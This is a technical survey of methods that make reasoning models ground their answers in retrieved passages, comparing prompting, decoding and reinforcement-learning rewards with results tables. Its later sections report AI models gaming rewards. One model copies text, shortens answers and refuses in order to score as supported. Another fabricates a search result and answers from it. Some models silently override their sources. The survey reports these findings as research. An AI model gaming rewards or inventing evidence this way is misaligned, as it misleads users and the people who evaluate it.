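This is the first repair to try when the supplied text defines the answer, as a contract or company policy does. It is risky when the retriever returns false documents, because models told to use only the document followed false documents every time in Jeripity Venkata's tests. Warning signs are more copied errors and more "I don't know" replies to questions the model answers correctly without passages.

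### Switching thinking off

In models that can answer with or without thinking, an empty pair of thinking tags after the question turns thinking off, as *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) explains. The model then goes straight to its answer. Its weights stay the same, so the switch can't remove a habit learned in training.

Switching thinking off works well for questions that state exactly what to look up, especially when the answer is a code, dose or other text that the model must copy verbatim. In the dictionary test by Whitecross and Rahimi, Qwen3-8B was about 9 points more accurate on direct look-ups with thinking off. But on questions that combine facts from several passages, the Qwen3 models tested by Chen and colleagues usually scored higher with thinking on. An operator who handles both kinds of question can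 send only the look-ups to the faster, non-thinking mode.

### Moving the passages into the trace

Tang and colleagues proposed a method called Passage Injection, which works as follows:

1. Put only the question in the prompt.
2. Start the reasoning trace for the model by writing in the retrieved passages and an instruction on how to use them.
3. Let the model continue the trace, close it and answer.

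Reasoning models often catch mistakes in their own traces, so Tang and colleagues hoped the models would check the passages the same way. As a control, the researchers put the instruction in the trace but left the passages in the prompt. The table shows F1 scores with the top five Wikipedia passages from BM25, a standard keyword-based retriever. CWQ is ComplexWebQuestions, another multi-hop dataset, and the average gives every question equal weight.

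| Model | Method | 2Wiki bridge | 2Wiki comparison | 2Wiki compose | 2Wiki inference | HotpotQA bridge | HotpotQA comparison | CWQ | PopQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No passages | 40.0 | 56.0 | 10.6 | 21.2 | 22.2 | 64.6 | 38.2 | 21.3 | 27.39 |
| | Ordinary RAG | 30.7 | 47.2 | 15.6 | 21.2 | 35.4 | 64.1 | 31.7 | 32.7 | 32.45 |
| | Instruction only | 47.5 | 62.8 | 19.0 | 35.1 | 40.5 | 69.9 | 38.4 | 35.3 | 38.60 |
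| | Injection | 53.3 | 65.4 | 21.1 | 35.6 | 40.4 | 72.8 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 40.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | No passages | 49.0 | 59.8 | 12.1 | 24.1 | 25.6 | 66.4 | 41.8 | 24.6 | 30.85 |
| | Ordinary RAG | 39.9 | 56.3 | 19.2 | 29.1 | 39.7 | 69.6 | 34.7 | 33.9 | 36.29 |
| | Instruction only | 52.4 | 64.8 | 21.5 | 39.6 | 42.4 | 71.4 | 38.5 | 35.8 | 40.19 |
| | Injection | 56.6 | 65.6 | 21.4 | 37.3 | 43.0 | 72.7 | 41.5 | 36.9 | 41.31 |
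| Qwen3-32B | No passages | 53.2 | 56.6 | 12.7 | 25.1 | 26.9 | 69.0 | 42.0 | 24.8 | 31.45 |
| | Ordinary RAG | 51.0 | 66.7 | 22.8 | 37.4 | 43.3 | 72.2 | 39.9 | 35.6 | 40.56 |
| | Instruction only | 49.0 | 64.1 | 22.2 | 41.0 | 42.4 | 69.1 | 39.2 | 35.1 | 39.77 |
| | Injection | 58.6 | 70.2 | 25.2 | 45.5 | 45.0 | 75.3 | 42.9 | 37.4 | 43.41 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | No passages | 49.4 | 58.1 | 12.4 | 25.2 | 24.9 | 66.5 | 41.7 | 23.1 | 30.17 |
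| | Ordinary RAG | 53.4 | 69.6 | 25.0 | 42.0 | 44.3 | 73.6 | 41.9 | 37.6 | 42.63 |
| | Instruction only | 55.9 | 69.7 | 26.1 | 47.4 | 45.1 | 74.5 | 44.1 | 37.6 | 43.55 |
| | Injection | 55.8 | 69.5 | 26.5 | 46.7 | 44.4 | 74.1 | 45.0 | 38.5 | 43.84 |

Injection had the highest average for all four models, but in three of them the instruction alone produced more than three-quarters of its gain over ordinary RAG. In Qwen3-32B, the instruction alone lowered the average slightly, so the whole improvement came from moving the passages. Tang and colleagues didn't test the same instruction in an ordinary prompt, which would be even simpler.

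The Qwen3-8B results suggest that injection mainly limits the damage from bad passages. Injection beat ordinary RAG by 8 to 23 points in the five of eight columns where ordinary RAG made the model worse or didn't help, but by only 4 to 6 points in the three where ordinary RAG had already helped.

Controlled tests support this reading. When Tang and colleagues supplied random passages, injection nearly always beat ordinary RAG. The advantage was especially clear on ConFiQA, an existing dataset whose passages replace the correct answer with a false one. Injection made little difference to the larger models when they received only gold passages, so most of their gain must come from handling bad passages.

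The distilled R1 model gained only 1.2 points. Tang and colleagues suspect that a model that learned reasoning by imitation responds less to changes in its trace. The distilled model also had less room to improve, since it started with the highest ordinary RAG score of the four. After injection, it finished within half a point of Qwen3-32B.

Injection also saves output. Qwen3-32B's average response fell from 2,267 characters to 1,199 on ComplexWebQuestions and from 1,760 to 787 on PopQA.

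Injection suits noisy retrieval and models that let the operator write the start of the trace, which usually means open-weight ones. Its likely failure is that the model rejects retrieved text that is correct. In one example, a passage placed Northern Ireland in the United States, and injection led the model to correct it. The same behavior would be harmful if the model "corrected" an unusual contract clause. An operator should therefore test injection on true passages that contradict the answers the model gives without retrieval.

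### Changing how the model chooses words

Contrastive decoding compares the model's next-word probabilities with and without the passages. In the version called context-aware decoding, which *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) describes, the software exaggerates the difference:

*score = (1 + α) × log(probability with passages) − α × log(probability without passages)*

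Suppose the model gives its remembered answer a probability of 0.8 without the passage and 0.6 with it, while the passage's answer rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The model would normally still give the remembered answer. With α = 1, the scores correspond to 0.6²/0.8 = 0.45 for the remembered answer and 0.4²/0.2 = 0.8 for the passage's answer, so the model gives the passage's answer, even if it is wrong.

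Hagström and colleagues built CUB to test whether such techniques work across different kinds of passage. They compared seven techniques on 11 models, though not every technique works with every model:

- Fine-tuning, the only one that retrains the model.
- Prompting, which picks the best of 12 prompts for each model and dataset.
- Multi-agent, in which separate calls to the model judge whether the passage is relevant and whether the answer is faithful to it, and the model then corrects itself.
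- PH3 +context, which suppresses attention heads that recall stored facts.
- PH3 +memory, which suppresses heads that read the context.
- COIECD, a form of contrastive decoding that adjusts the probabilities only where it detects a conflict.
- ACD, which mixes the two sets of probabilities according to how uncertain each is, to limit the effect of irrelevant passages.

A model scores on gold and conflicting passages when it gives the passage's answer, and on irrelevant passages when it keeps its closed-book answer, even if that answer is wrong. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Natural Questions, along with its accuracy when the passage was irrelevant.

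| Technique | Gold | Conflicting | Irrelevant | Accuracy, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 65.0 | 31.0 | 47.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 59.6 | 52.7 | 48.1 | 35.3 |
| Prompting | 75.8 | 66.7 | 29.1 | 46.0 |
| Multi-agent | 66.1 | 52.2 | 73.3 | 40.9 |
| PH3 +context | 75.3 | 64.4 | 26.9 | 44.1 |
| PH3 +memory | 76.4 | 66.1 | 30.9 | 47.7 |
| COIECD | 76.2 | 60.1 | 40.8 | 48.2 |
| ACD | 76.3 | 62.1 | 44.6 | 49.3 |

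The multi-agent technique raised the score on irrelevant passages by 42 points but lowered it by 10 on gold passages and 13 on conflicting ones. One reason for the drops is that models sometimes labeled a passage irrelevant because it contradicted what they had learned in training. A relevance check can therefore discard the updated facts that retrieval was meant to supply.

Keeping the closed-book answer also made this model less accurate. For 14% of the "irrelevant" passages, at least five of nine models switched to the correct answer after reading the passage, so some of these passages were probably useful. If the results are weighted for a retriever that returns 60% gold, 10% conflicting and 30% irrelevant passages, the multi-agent technique raises the CUB score by 5.4 points but lowers accuracy by 7.8. Operators should therefore choose a technique by its accuracy on their own mix of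 passages.

Effects on artificial data can be much larger. On CounterFact, a better prompt raised the same model's score on conflicting passages from 25.9 to 98.6 but cut its score on irrelevant ones from 84.5 to 35.3. The default CounterFact prompt contained no instructions, which left a lot of room for improvement. On the fact-checking dataset DRUID, PH3 +memory raised the score on conflicting passages from 57.1 to 81.4 but cut the score on gold passages from 87.8 to 3.1. The model probably replied "None" to nearly everything, which is the right reply to many of DRUID's conflicting passages because they are insufficient.

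CUB includes no reasoning models, so it doesn't test how these techniques affect a long reasoning trace. Decoding methods need token probabilities and extra computation for every word, and PH3 needs access to the weights and extensive tuning. These techniques make the most sense for an operator who runs an open-weight model and knows which kind of passage causes the model's errors.

Newer methods try to avoid always favouring the retrieved passage. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* uses attention patterns to predict a conflict between the passage and the model's memory before adjusting the output probabilities. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) criticises earlier contrastive methods for always favouring the context. *TrustMargin* (2026) chooses between the model's answer without passages and its answer with them.

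### Retrieving while the model reasons

Sometimes it is impossible to know at the start which passages a question will need. For example, to name the director of the Best Picture winner from the year the Berlin Wall fell, a system needs the film's title before it can search for the director. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) introduces REALM-Retrieve for such questions. The method leaves the answering model unchanged but requires training several small helper modules.

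One helper splits the trace into steps of about 127 tokens. After each step, the system calculates an uncertainty score:

*uncertainty = 0.40 × stated doubt + 0.35 × entity uncertainty + 0.25 × disagreement*

Stated doubt comes from the model's rating of its own confidence. Entity uncertainty is high when the collection covers the names in the step sparsely or ambiguously. For important steps, the system also samples three continuations and measures how much they disagree. A second helper uses the score and the search history to decide whether to search. If it decides to search, the system pauses the model, adds the evidence after the completed step and lets the model continue.

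The table shows results on MuSiQue for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. IRCoT is an older method that searches after every sentence.

| Method | F1 | Searches per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 48.7 | 0 | 12.4 |
| Ordinary RAG | 59.4 | 1.0 | 13.2 |
| IRCoT | 65.4 | 3.4 | 18.7 |
| REALM-Retrieve, random timing | 62.7 | 1.8 | Not reported |
| REALM-Retrieve | 71.2 | 1.8 | 14.1 |

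Searching at random times lowered the score by 8.5 points with the same number of searches, so the timing matters. But the system also gave the model better passages than ordinary RAG did. On HotpotQA, its top five results contained 81.3% of the supporting evidence, compared with 68.4% for ordinary RAG. The gain over ordinary RAG therefore doesn't show that the model used its passages better. Putting the same passages in the prompt from the start would show how much their position in the trace matters.

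Training the helpers took 19,938 examples and 2,400 GPU-hours. An operator without those resources can use IRCoT, which got about half the improvement over ordinary RAG but took 5.5 seconds longer per question. Either method suits questions that need a chain of facts. REALM-Retrieve did worse than ordinary RAG on 12% of questions, mostly simple ones.

Guo and colleagues examined 847 failures. In 43%, the collection lacked the information; in 31%, the search interrupted the model while it was still exploring approaches; and in 26%, the query was poor. Searches in successful traces tended to come about 20% and 50% of the way through, while those in failed traces were more evenly spread. Operators can look for the same pattern in their search logs.

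### Retrieving procedures instead of documents

For mathematics, science and coding problems, the model may need a method more than a fact. Wu and colleagues designed Reasoning Memory to supply methods after their pilot study found that general documents often failed to help reasoning models. They took worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1 from a public dataset and had QwQ-32B split each one into smaller questions, with a short procedure for each. This produced 32 million pairs of questions and procedures.

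When the model answers a question, the system starts its reasoning trace with an unfinished sentence about searching for a similar, more basic problem. The model completes the sentence with a query, and the retriever compares the query with the stored questions. The system then inserts the procedure for the matching question into the trace as a hint.

One competition problem is to find the sum of all bases *b* above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The model's query was for the decimal value of 17 in base *b*, and the hint explained how to convert between bases. Converting the numbers gives *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7, but the model still has to work out that *b* + 7 must divide 56, which leaves bases 21 and 49, which sum to 70.

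In the main setting, the system makes up to eight attempts, divided among three different hints. It then favours shorter traces, because a long trace often means that the model is unsure:

*score of an attempt = (longest trace − this trace) / (longest trace − shortest trace)*

The method drops hints with a very low average score and keeps the four best remaining attempts. The table shows average accuracy over six benchmarks. The middle column shows the accuracy from preferring short traces in the same way, but without retrieval.

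| Model | No retrieval | Short traces only | Reasoning Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.413 | 0.435 | 0.455 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 0.454 | 0.526 | 0.593 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.634 | 0.638 | 0.693 |
| Average | 0.500 | 0.533 | 0.580 |

About two-fifths of the 8-point average gain therefore comes from choosing short traces. The content of the hints also seems to matter, at least for OpenThinker3-7B. On AIME 2024, with 30 attempts per problem, the model scored 0.758 with real hints and 0.547 when Wu and colleagues kept the query but left the hint empty. For the distilled Llama model, the difference was 0.020, equivalent to less than one problem.

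Arabzadeh and colleagues provide separate evidence that the solution method is the useful part. On AIME, retrieving another model's thinking traces helped all the models they tested more than retrieving only its final answers to the same problems.

The search adds less than two seconds, but generating eight attempts makes each answer take much more compute. Reasoning Memory is worth considering for hard problems where accuracy justifies the extra compute. It may add little if the model has already trained on similar solutions. A Llama model that had probably trained on the same dataset fell from 0.553 to 0.534 on GPQA-Diamond. Queries full of numbers copied from the problem tend to retrieve irrelevant procedures.

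### Choosing a repair

1. Check whether the passages contain enough to answer. If they don't, improve the retriever first. Try retrieval during reasoning if later searches depend on earlier facts, or procedures if the model lacks a method.
2. If the evidence is there, delete any instruction to think step by step. Add the combined prompt if the answer must come only from the text.
3. Run the same questions with thinking on and off. Switch it off for direct look-ups, exact copying and summaries if accuracy and grounding are at least as good without it. Leave it on for questions that combine several facts, unless the test shows a loss.
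4. If bad passages still spoil correct answers, try the instruction-only version of Passage Injection, then the full version. Where the model doesn't allow access to its trace, try a separate relevance check, and make sure that it doesn't reject passages just for contradicting the model.
5. Consider decoding methods or changes to attention heads only if errors persist with one known type of passage and the operator controls the model.
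6. After each change, repeat the tests with gold, conflicting and irrelevant passages, and weight the changes in accuracy by how often the real retriever returns each type. Undo the change if the weighted result is no better.

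## Training models to find and quote evidence

An operator who controls a model's weights can train it to find and use evidence. Three published methods do this with reinforcement learning and differ mainly in what they reward. CARE rewards quoting text that occurs in the context, RecaLLM rewards quoting the right passage, and VERITAS rewards reasoning that takes search results into account.

### CARE: quoting inside the trace

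Passage Injection puts whole passages into the reasoning trace. With CARE, introduced by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Context Fidelity via Native Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, the model learns to pick out the relevant sentences itself. The training examples come from HotpotQA, whose creators labelled the sentences that support each answer:

1. DeepSeek-R1 answers each question from the supplied text, and the researchers keep only the traces that reach the right answer.
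2. DeepSeek-V3 inserts the labelled sentences into the trace, word for word, each just before the conclusion that depends on it.
3. A pair of markers goes around each inserted sentence.

The second step is there because R1 may have reached some of its right answers from memory. The process yields 7,739 traces, and the model first learns to imitate them. It then goes through reinforcement learning with the algorithm used for DeepSeek-R1, making five attempts at each question:

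*reward = 0.7 × accuracy + 0.1 × format + 0.2 × quotation*

Accuracy is the F1 overlap with the correct answer. An attempt earns the quotation reward if it contains marked quotes and all of them appear in the context. This stage needs no labelled evidence, so it can use any dataset of questions with texts and answers. Training starts with short texts and gradually moves to longer ones that need longer answers.

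The table shows the average F1 on four question-answering datasets and a separate F1 on CofCA, which uses Wikipedia text with altered facts and counts the altered answer as correct.

| Model | Four datasets, untrained | Four datasets, CARE | CofCA, untrained | CofCA, CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.54 | 59.83 | 48.14 | 61.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.79 | 56.81 | 58.38 | 64.56 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.64 | 61.63 | 64.40 | 67.75 |

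These gains overstate what quoting contributes, because some of the improvement must come from reasoning before answering. The 7B and 8B models without CARE training wrote 6 to 25 tokens on average, while the CARE versions wrote 560 to 942. Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with parts of the method left out, which gives a better comparison. The average in this comparison includes CofCA, and MultiFieldQA is a set of questions about single long documents.

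| Training | Average, five datasets | CofCA | MultiFieldQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.25 | 58.38 | 46.64 |
| Imitation only | 48.77 | 59.21 | 42.24 |
| Plus reinforcement learning without the quotation reward | 54.39 | 57.26 | 37.66 |
| Plus the quotation reward | 56.24 | 60.60 | 38.33 |
| Plus the move to longer texts | 58.36 | 64.56 | 48.11 |

The quotation reward accounts for 1.85 of the 10.11 points gained. Reinforcement learning without it accounts for 5.62, and the change of training questions for 2.12. Without the longer texts, the model got worse at questions about single documents, so an operator who copies only the reward could make a model worse at its main task.

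The CofCA scores fit the hypothesis that answer-only rewards teach models to neglect their context. Reinforcement learning without the quotation reward lowered the CofCA score by about two points while raising the overall average, and adding the quotation reward more than reversed the drop. However, a difference of about two points on one model is weak evidence.

### RecaLLM: quotes that can't contain a copying error

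Whitecross and Rahimi designed RecaLLM for the copying failures they had found after reasoning. The model can write a special token that opens a quote and another that closes it. Between the two, the software allows only tokens that continue an exact copy of some earlier text. If *c* is the searchable text and *r* is the *k* tokens quoted so far, the allowed set is:

*A(c, r) = every token v for which some position i has c(i) … c(i+k−1) = r and c(i+k) = v*

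Suppose the context is "The clinic opens at nine and the pharmacy opens at ten", and each word is one token.

| Quote so far | Allowed next word |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Any word in the sentence |
| opens | at |
| opens at | nine, ten |
| pharmacy opens at | ten |

The closing token is always allowed too, and every other token gets a probability of zero. The model therefore can't change the pharmacy's opening time to six o'clock when it quotes the sentence. It can still quote the clinic's hours when the user asked about the pharmacy, because the rule guarantees an exact copy but not a relevant one. The searchable text also includes what the model has already written, so if its trace had earlier given the pharmacy's opening time as six, the rule would let it quote that mistake.

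Reinforcement learning has to teach the model what to quote and when. Whitecross and Rahimi first had GPT-5.2 rewrite correct traces from six other models so that they quoted their sources, which produced 1,795 examples for imitation. They then used 20,000 training questions of ten kinds, with contexts of up to about 10,000 tokens. Some questions, such as short mathematics problems, need no quotes, so that the model also learns when quoting is pointless. The reward is:

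*reward = 0.2 × format + 0.4 × additive + 0.4 × multiplicative*

*additive = (answer + evidence) / 2*

*multiplicative = √((answer + 0.01) × (evidence + 0.01)) − 0.01*

The answer score depends on the task. For most tasks, the evidence score measures how well the quotes overlap with the gold passages. It compares positions in the text:

*overlap = 2 × shared characters / (length of gold passage + length of quote)*

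For ordinary questions, an overlap of 0.4 gets full marks. A 100-character quote from a 400-character gold passage reaches exactly 0.4, so copying the rest of the passage does not raise the score. The scoring also penalizes very frequent or malformed quotes.

The multiplicative part is there to stop a model from collecting most of the reward for only half the job:

| Attempt, in the right format | Answer | Evidence | Additive | Multiplicative | Total |
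|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, no evidence | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Half marks on both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Full marks on both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The additive part alone would give the first two attempts the same score. But it is useful early in training because it gives the model some signal to learn from when few attempts get both the answer and the evidence right.

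RULER, in the table below, is a mostly synthetic benchmark that tests how well models find and track items in long prompts. HELMET covers seven types of more realistic tasks. "Short" means 4,000 to 32,000 tokens and "long" means 64,000 to 128,000.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | RecaLLM-Qwen | Llama-3.1-8B | RecaLLM-Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup after a sum, short | 23.0 | 97.6 | 13.3 | 90.9 |
| Lookup after a sum, long | 7.5 | 86.3 | 1.2 | 51.7 |
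| RULER, average | 81.8 | 92.8 | 80.9 | 87.7 |
| HELMET, average | 37.4 | 53.5 | 35.7 | 53.4 |
| HELMET, RAG questions | 58.6 | 69.4 | 63.0 | 68.1 |
| HELMET, long-document questions | 33.2 | 35.5 | 36.3 | 34.8 |
| HELMET, summaries | 41.3 | 44.0 | 39.2 | 31.0 |

The lookup results are very strong, but 2,000 of the training questions were lookups of this kind. Practice at the training tasks also helped where quoting couldn't. The Qwen version's score for counting votes in a long list rose from 45.8 to 87.7 at short lengths. The RULER and HELMET results are better evidence, since the untrained models got the same instruction to reason, but most of the HELMET gain comes from exact lookup, classification from examples and re-ranking passages. For someone running a RAG system, the relevant gain is 5 to 11 points, and the Llama version got 8 points worse at summaries.

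At the longest lengths, the Llama version often stopped quoting, and its accuracy fell as it quoted less. An operator can check the logs for this drop in quoting without knowing any correct answers.

Requiring exact copying may not be desirable for ordinary RAG. Whitecross and Rahimi trained another Qwen version with the same reward but let it write freely inside its quotes. It scored 78.3 on HELMET's RAG questions, against 69.4 for the full method, and also did better on single-hop and multi-hop questions like those in its training. On lookups after a sum, however, it averaged 72.1 over all lengths, against 92.8 for the full method. The copying rule therefore seems useful for codes, doses and clause numbers, while the evidence reward alone may suit general questions better. Each version was trained only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

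### VERITAS: rewarding agreement between search, trace and answer

Some models run their own searches as they reason. Search-R1 is a well-known example, trained with a reward for the correct final answer. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, defined three scores for such models, each a share of cases that pass a yes-or-no check:

- Think–Search: does each query follow from the reasoning just before it?
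- Information–Think: does the reasoning after a search take account of what the search returned?
- Think–Answer: does the last piece of reasoning support the final answer?

On HotpotQA, Search-R1 scored 0.817 on Think–Search but only 0.564 on Information–Think, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. It scored 0.774 on Think–Answer, which a program checked by looking for the answer's text in the reasoning. In one case, the model had to find the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. Its search returned a page that listed Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman as the parents of a banker. The model wrote that there was no information about her husband, repeated the same search, and answered "partner".

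A low Information–Think score doesn't prove that the model ignored the evidence. Another version of Search-R1, with an added reward for correct formatting, scored only 0.236 because it often went straight to its next query without commenting on the documents. It still answered 43.6% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 43.3% for the first version, so the documents may well have influenced its answers even when the trace didn't mention them.

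The VERITAS reward adds two of these scores to Search-R1's original reward:

*reward = 1.0 × correct answer + 0.05 × Information–Think + 0.02 × Think–Answer*

Zhou and colleagues left out Think–Search because the models already did well on it. A right answer with poor reasoning still earns 1.0, while a wrong answer with perfect reasoning earns only 0.07, so the new terms mostly affect how attempts that are equally right or wrong rank against each other. Using Claude to judge every attempt would have been too slow and expensive, so they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate its judgements. The Qwen model agreed with a human on 91 of 100 examples. They rewarded only correct answers during the first pass through the training data, then phased in the other terms.

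The table gives averages over seven datasets for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Reward | Correct answers | Information–Think | Think–Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only (Search-R1) | 43.1% | 0.608 | 0.808 |
| Plus format | 43.6% | 0.363 | 0.150 |
| Plus Information–Think | 44.7% | 0.697 | 0.869 |
| Plus Think–Answer | 43.9% | 0.652 | 0.865 |
| Plus both | 44.5% | 0.693 | 0.870 |
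| Plus Information–Think from the start | 43.3% | 0.766 | Not reported |

The gain in accuracy is small but probably real. Three runs with the Information–Think reward gave 44.2%, 44.6% and 44.5%, all above the baseline, although the baseline is a single trained model. The rise in Information–Think is harder to trust because the same judge rewarded the models during training and scored them afterward. Some of the rise could come from the model learning to write what that judge scores highly. The last row also suggests this, since the model that received the new reward from the start had the highest Information–Think score but was barely more accurate than Search-R1.

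### What each reward leaves unchecked

| Method | What earns the evidence reward | What training needs | How a model could earn it without using the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | Quotes that occur in the context | Labelled evidence for the imitation stage only | Quote any sentence |
| RecaLLM | Quotes that overlap with the gold passages | Gold passages for most tasks | Quote the right passage, then answer from memory |
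| VERITAS | Reasoning that takes account of the search results and contains the answer | A judge model | Mention the results, then answer from memory |

CARE's reward is the easiest to satisfy. An attempt that quotes an irrelevant sentence in the right format and gives a wrong answer still earns 0.3. If all five attempts at a question are wrong, training reinforces the ones that quoted something. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the model has to give the population of the city that contains a district called Yau Ma Tei North. In its trace, the model quotes the population of Hong Kong, the right city, but then also quotes the district's figure of 12,817 and answers incorrectly.

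In practice, the models don't seem to have ended up quoting mostly irrelevant text. Wang and colleagues found that CARE's quotes matched HotpotQA's labelled sentences better than those of the other methods they tried, on all three models. Whitecross and Rahimi found that the number of quotes per response fell during training from between 20 and 40 to between 5 and 7, while the quotes' overlap with the gold passages rose. When they removed the evidence reward, the model largely stopped quoting on several tasks, including re-ranking.

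None of these rewards checks whether the answer depends on the quote. To check this, developers would have to alter the passage during training, much as testers do, and reward the model only if its answer changed to match.

### When copying earns the reward

Quotes inside a trace do little harm if the final answer is short. The danger is greater when a reward applies to a long answer, as Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, showed with the obvious choice of reward, the share of sentences that the passages support. Copied sentences nearly always pass such a check. If *p* is the share of copied sentences:

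*reward = support rate of own sentences + p × (support rate of copied sentences − support rate of own sentences)*

In RAGTruth, a dataset of RAG answers with human labels, 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of the sentences they copied. If the reward is the share of sentences that are supported, then at these rates, raising the copied share from 20% to 80% increases the reward from about 0.90 to 0.96, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

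Qwen3.5-9B learned to do this. The table shows the results on ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers. All figures except length are percentages. An empty sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Correct answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
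| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Support reward | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| Plus a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| Plus a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

The model in the second row earns a nearly perfect reward, but its answers are less than a fifth of their original length and contain far fewer of the correct facts. Adding a penalty for copying made things worse, because the model learned that it could also score well by refusing to answer or by writing sentences with no checkable claims.

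Pham and colleagues' solution, Authored-Sentence Credit, scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it rather than copied it, it says more than the question does, and the passages support it. Training then compares each sentence's score with the scores of all the sentences from eight attempts at the same question. A copied sentence ranks last even in a good answer, where an answer-level reward would reinforce it.

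The tests covered four models and five datasets, three of which were not used in training. At the median, the error rate in sentences the models wrote themselves fell by 38%, according to a judge that had no role in the reward, and answers contained 46% more of these sentences that were supported. Two other judges rated the answers about the same overall as the untrained model's, so readers may not notice much difference in quality. The reward is also wrong for a system that must reproduce a dose or a contract clause exactly. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) offers a method for that task, which improves exact copying as the model writes, without retraining it.

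A model can also invent evidence. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* describes a search-trained model (2025) that wrote a fake search result listing Barack Obama and Elon Musk among the directors of *Inception*, then based its answer on it. Software can catch this by keeping a separate record of what the retriever returned and comparing it with the search results in the model's output.

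### Training a model to trust false passages

CARE's gains on CofCA come from following false text more often, so the same training could produce more wrong answers if the retriever sometimes returns false pages. Wang and colleagues, Whitecross and Rahimi, and Zhou and colleagues did not test how often their models reject a false passage when the question is about the real world.

*Beyond Belief* (2026) provides some indirect evidence of this risk. It studied misinformation in users' messages, not retrieved passages, and found that tuning a model only on genuine requests made it more willing to act than the untrained model. Training only on reliable passages could have a similar effect. The obvious precaution is to mix in false or irrelevant passages, each with the correct response, which might be to point out a conflict or to say that the passage doesn't answer the question.

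Other kinds of training have the opposite effect. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that post-training leads models to override false or harmful sources without telling the user, and that the problem grows as models become more capable. A capable model may therefore need training both to report what a source says and to flag what is wrong with it.

### Later rewards, and the question of size

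Several newer methods check each step of the trace, because models often reach correct answers despite bad steps. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people label each step of 437 traces. Of the traces with at least one unsupported or invalid step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. They chose traces that model judges had disagreed about, so the share could be quite different in ordinary use. Adding a step-level signal to reinforcement learning improved both accuracy and the reliability of the reasoning.

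*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for small reasoning models. A version of HHEM, Vectara's detector, checks each sentence of the trace against the context. At the first unsupported sentence, the software cuts the trace and has the model continue from the part that passed. The detector is the weak point, because HHEM did poorly on FaithBench and a model trained against a detector tends to learn to make the errors it misses.

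*MedAgent-R1* (2026), a method for medical questions, gives no reward for a correct answer unless the evidence supports the model's claims. This is a stricter version of RecaLLM's multiplication. It is meant to discourage guessing from memory and adding a superficial citation, which the paper argues is the easiest way to score well when only the answer is rewarded.

Improvements may not carry over to new material. In *FaithRL* (2026), the proportion of faithful steps rose by 31.1% on the kinds of question used in training but by only 6.5% on others. *Why2Speak* (2026) found no benefit from a reward meant to make a model's decisions depend more on its stated reasoning, and changing the random seed affected its results more than changing the reward did. Its task didn't involve retrieved passages, but CARE's 1.85-point gain from the quotation reward could also easily be within the variation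 between runs.

The main experiments also used small models, with at most 14 billion parameters in CARE, about 8 billion in RecaLLM, 7 billion in VERITAS and 9 billion in Authored-Sentence Credit. Larger models may benefit less from this training. In CARE's results on CofCA, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 6.2 points, while the 14-billion-parameter one gained 3.4. Recent large models already follow most passages that contradict them, so they have less to learn from being rewarded for it.

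Training a model to find and quote evidence is moderately expensive for a company that already trains models. RecaLLM used four A100 graphics processors, CARE used eight processors of a similar or newer kind, and VERITAS used 32 A100s, with each run taking several days. To justify the expense, the company would need to compare the result with the same model trained on the same questions but rewarded only for correct answers, using at least three runs of each. It should then test both versions on gold, conflicting and irrelevant passages from outside the training data, and record answer length, copied text and refusals along with accuracy.
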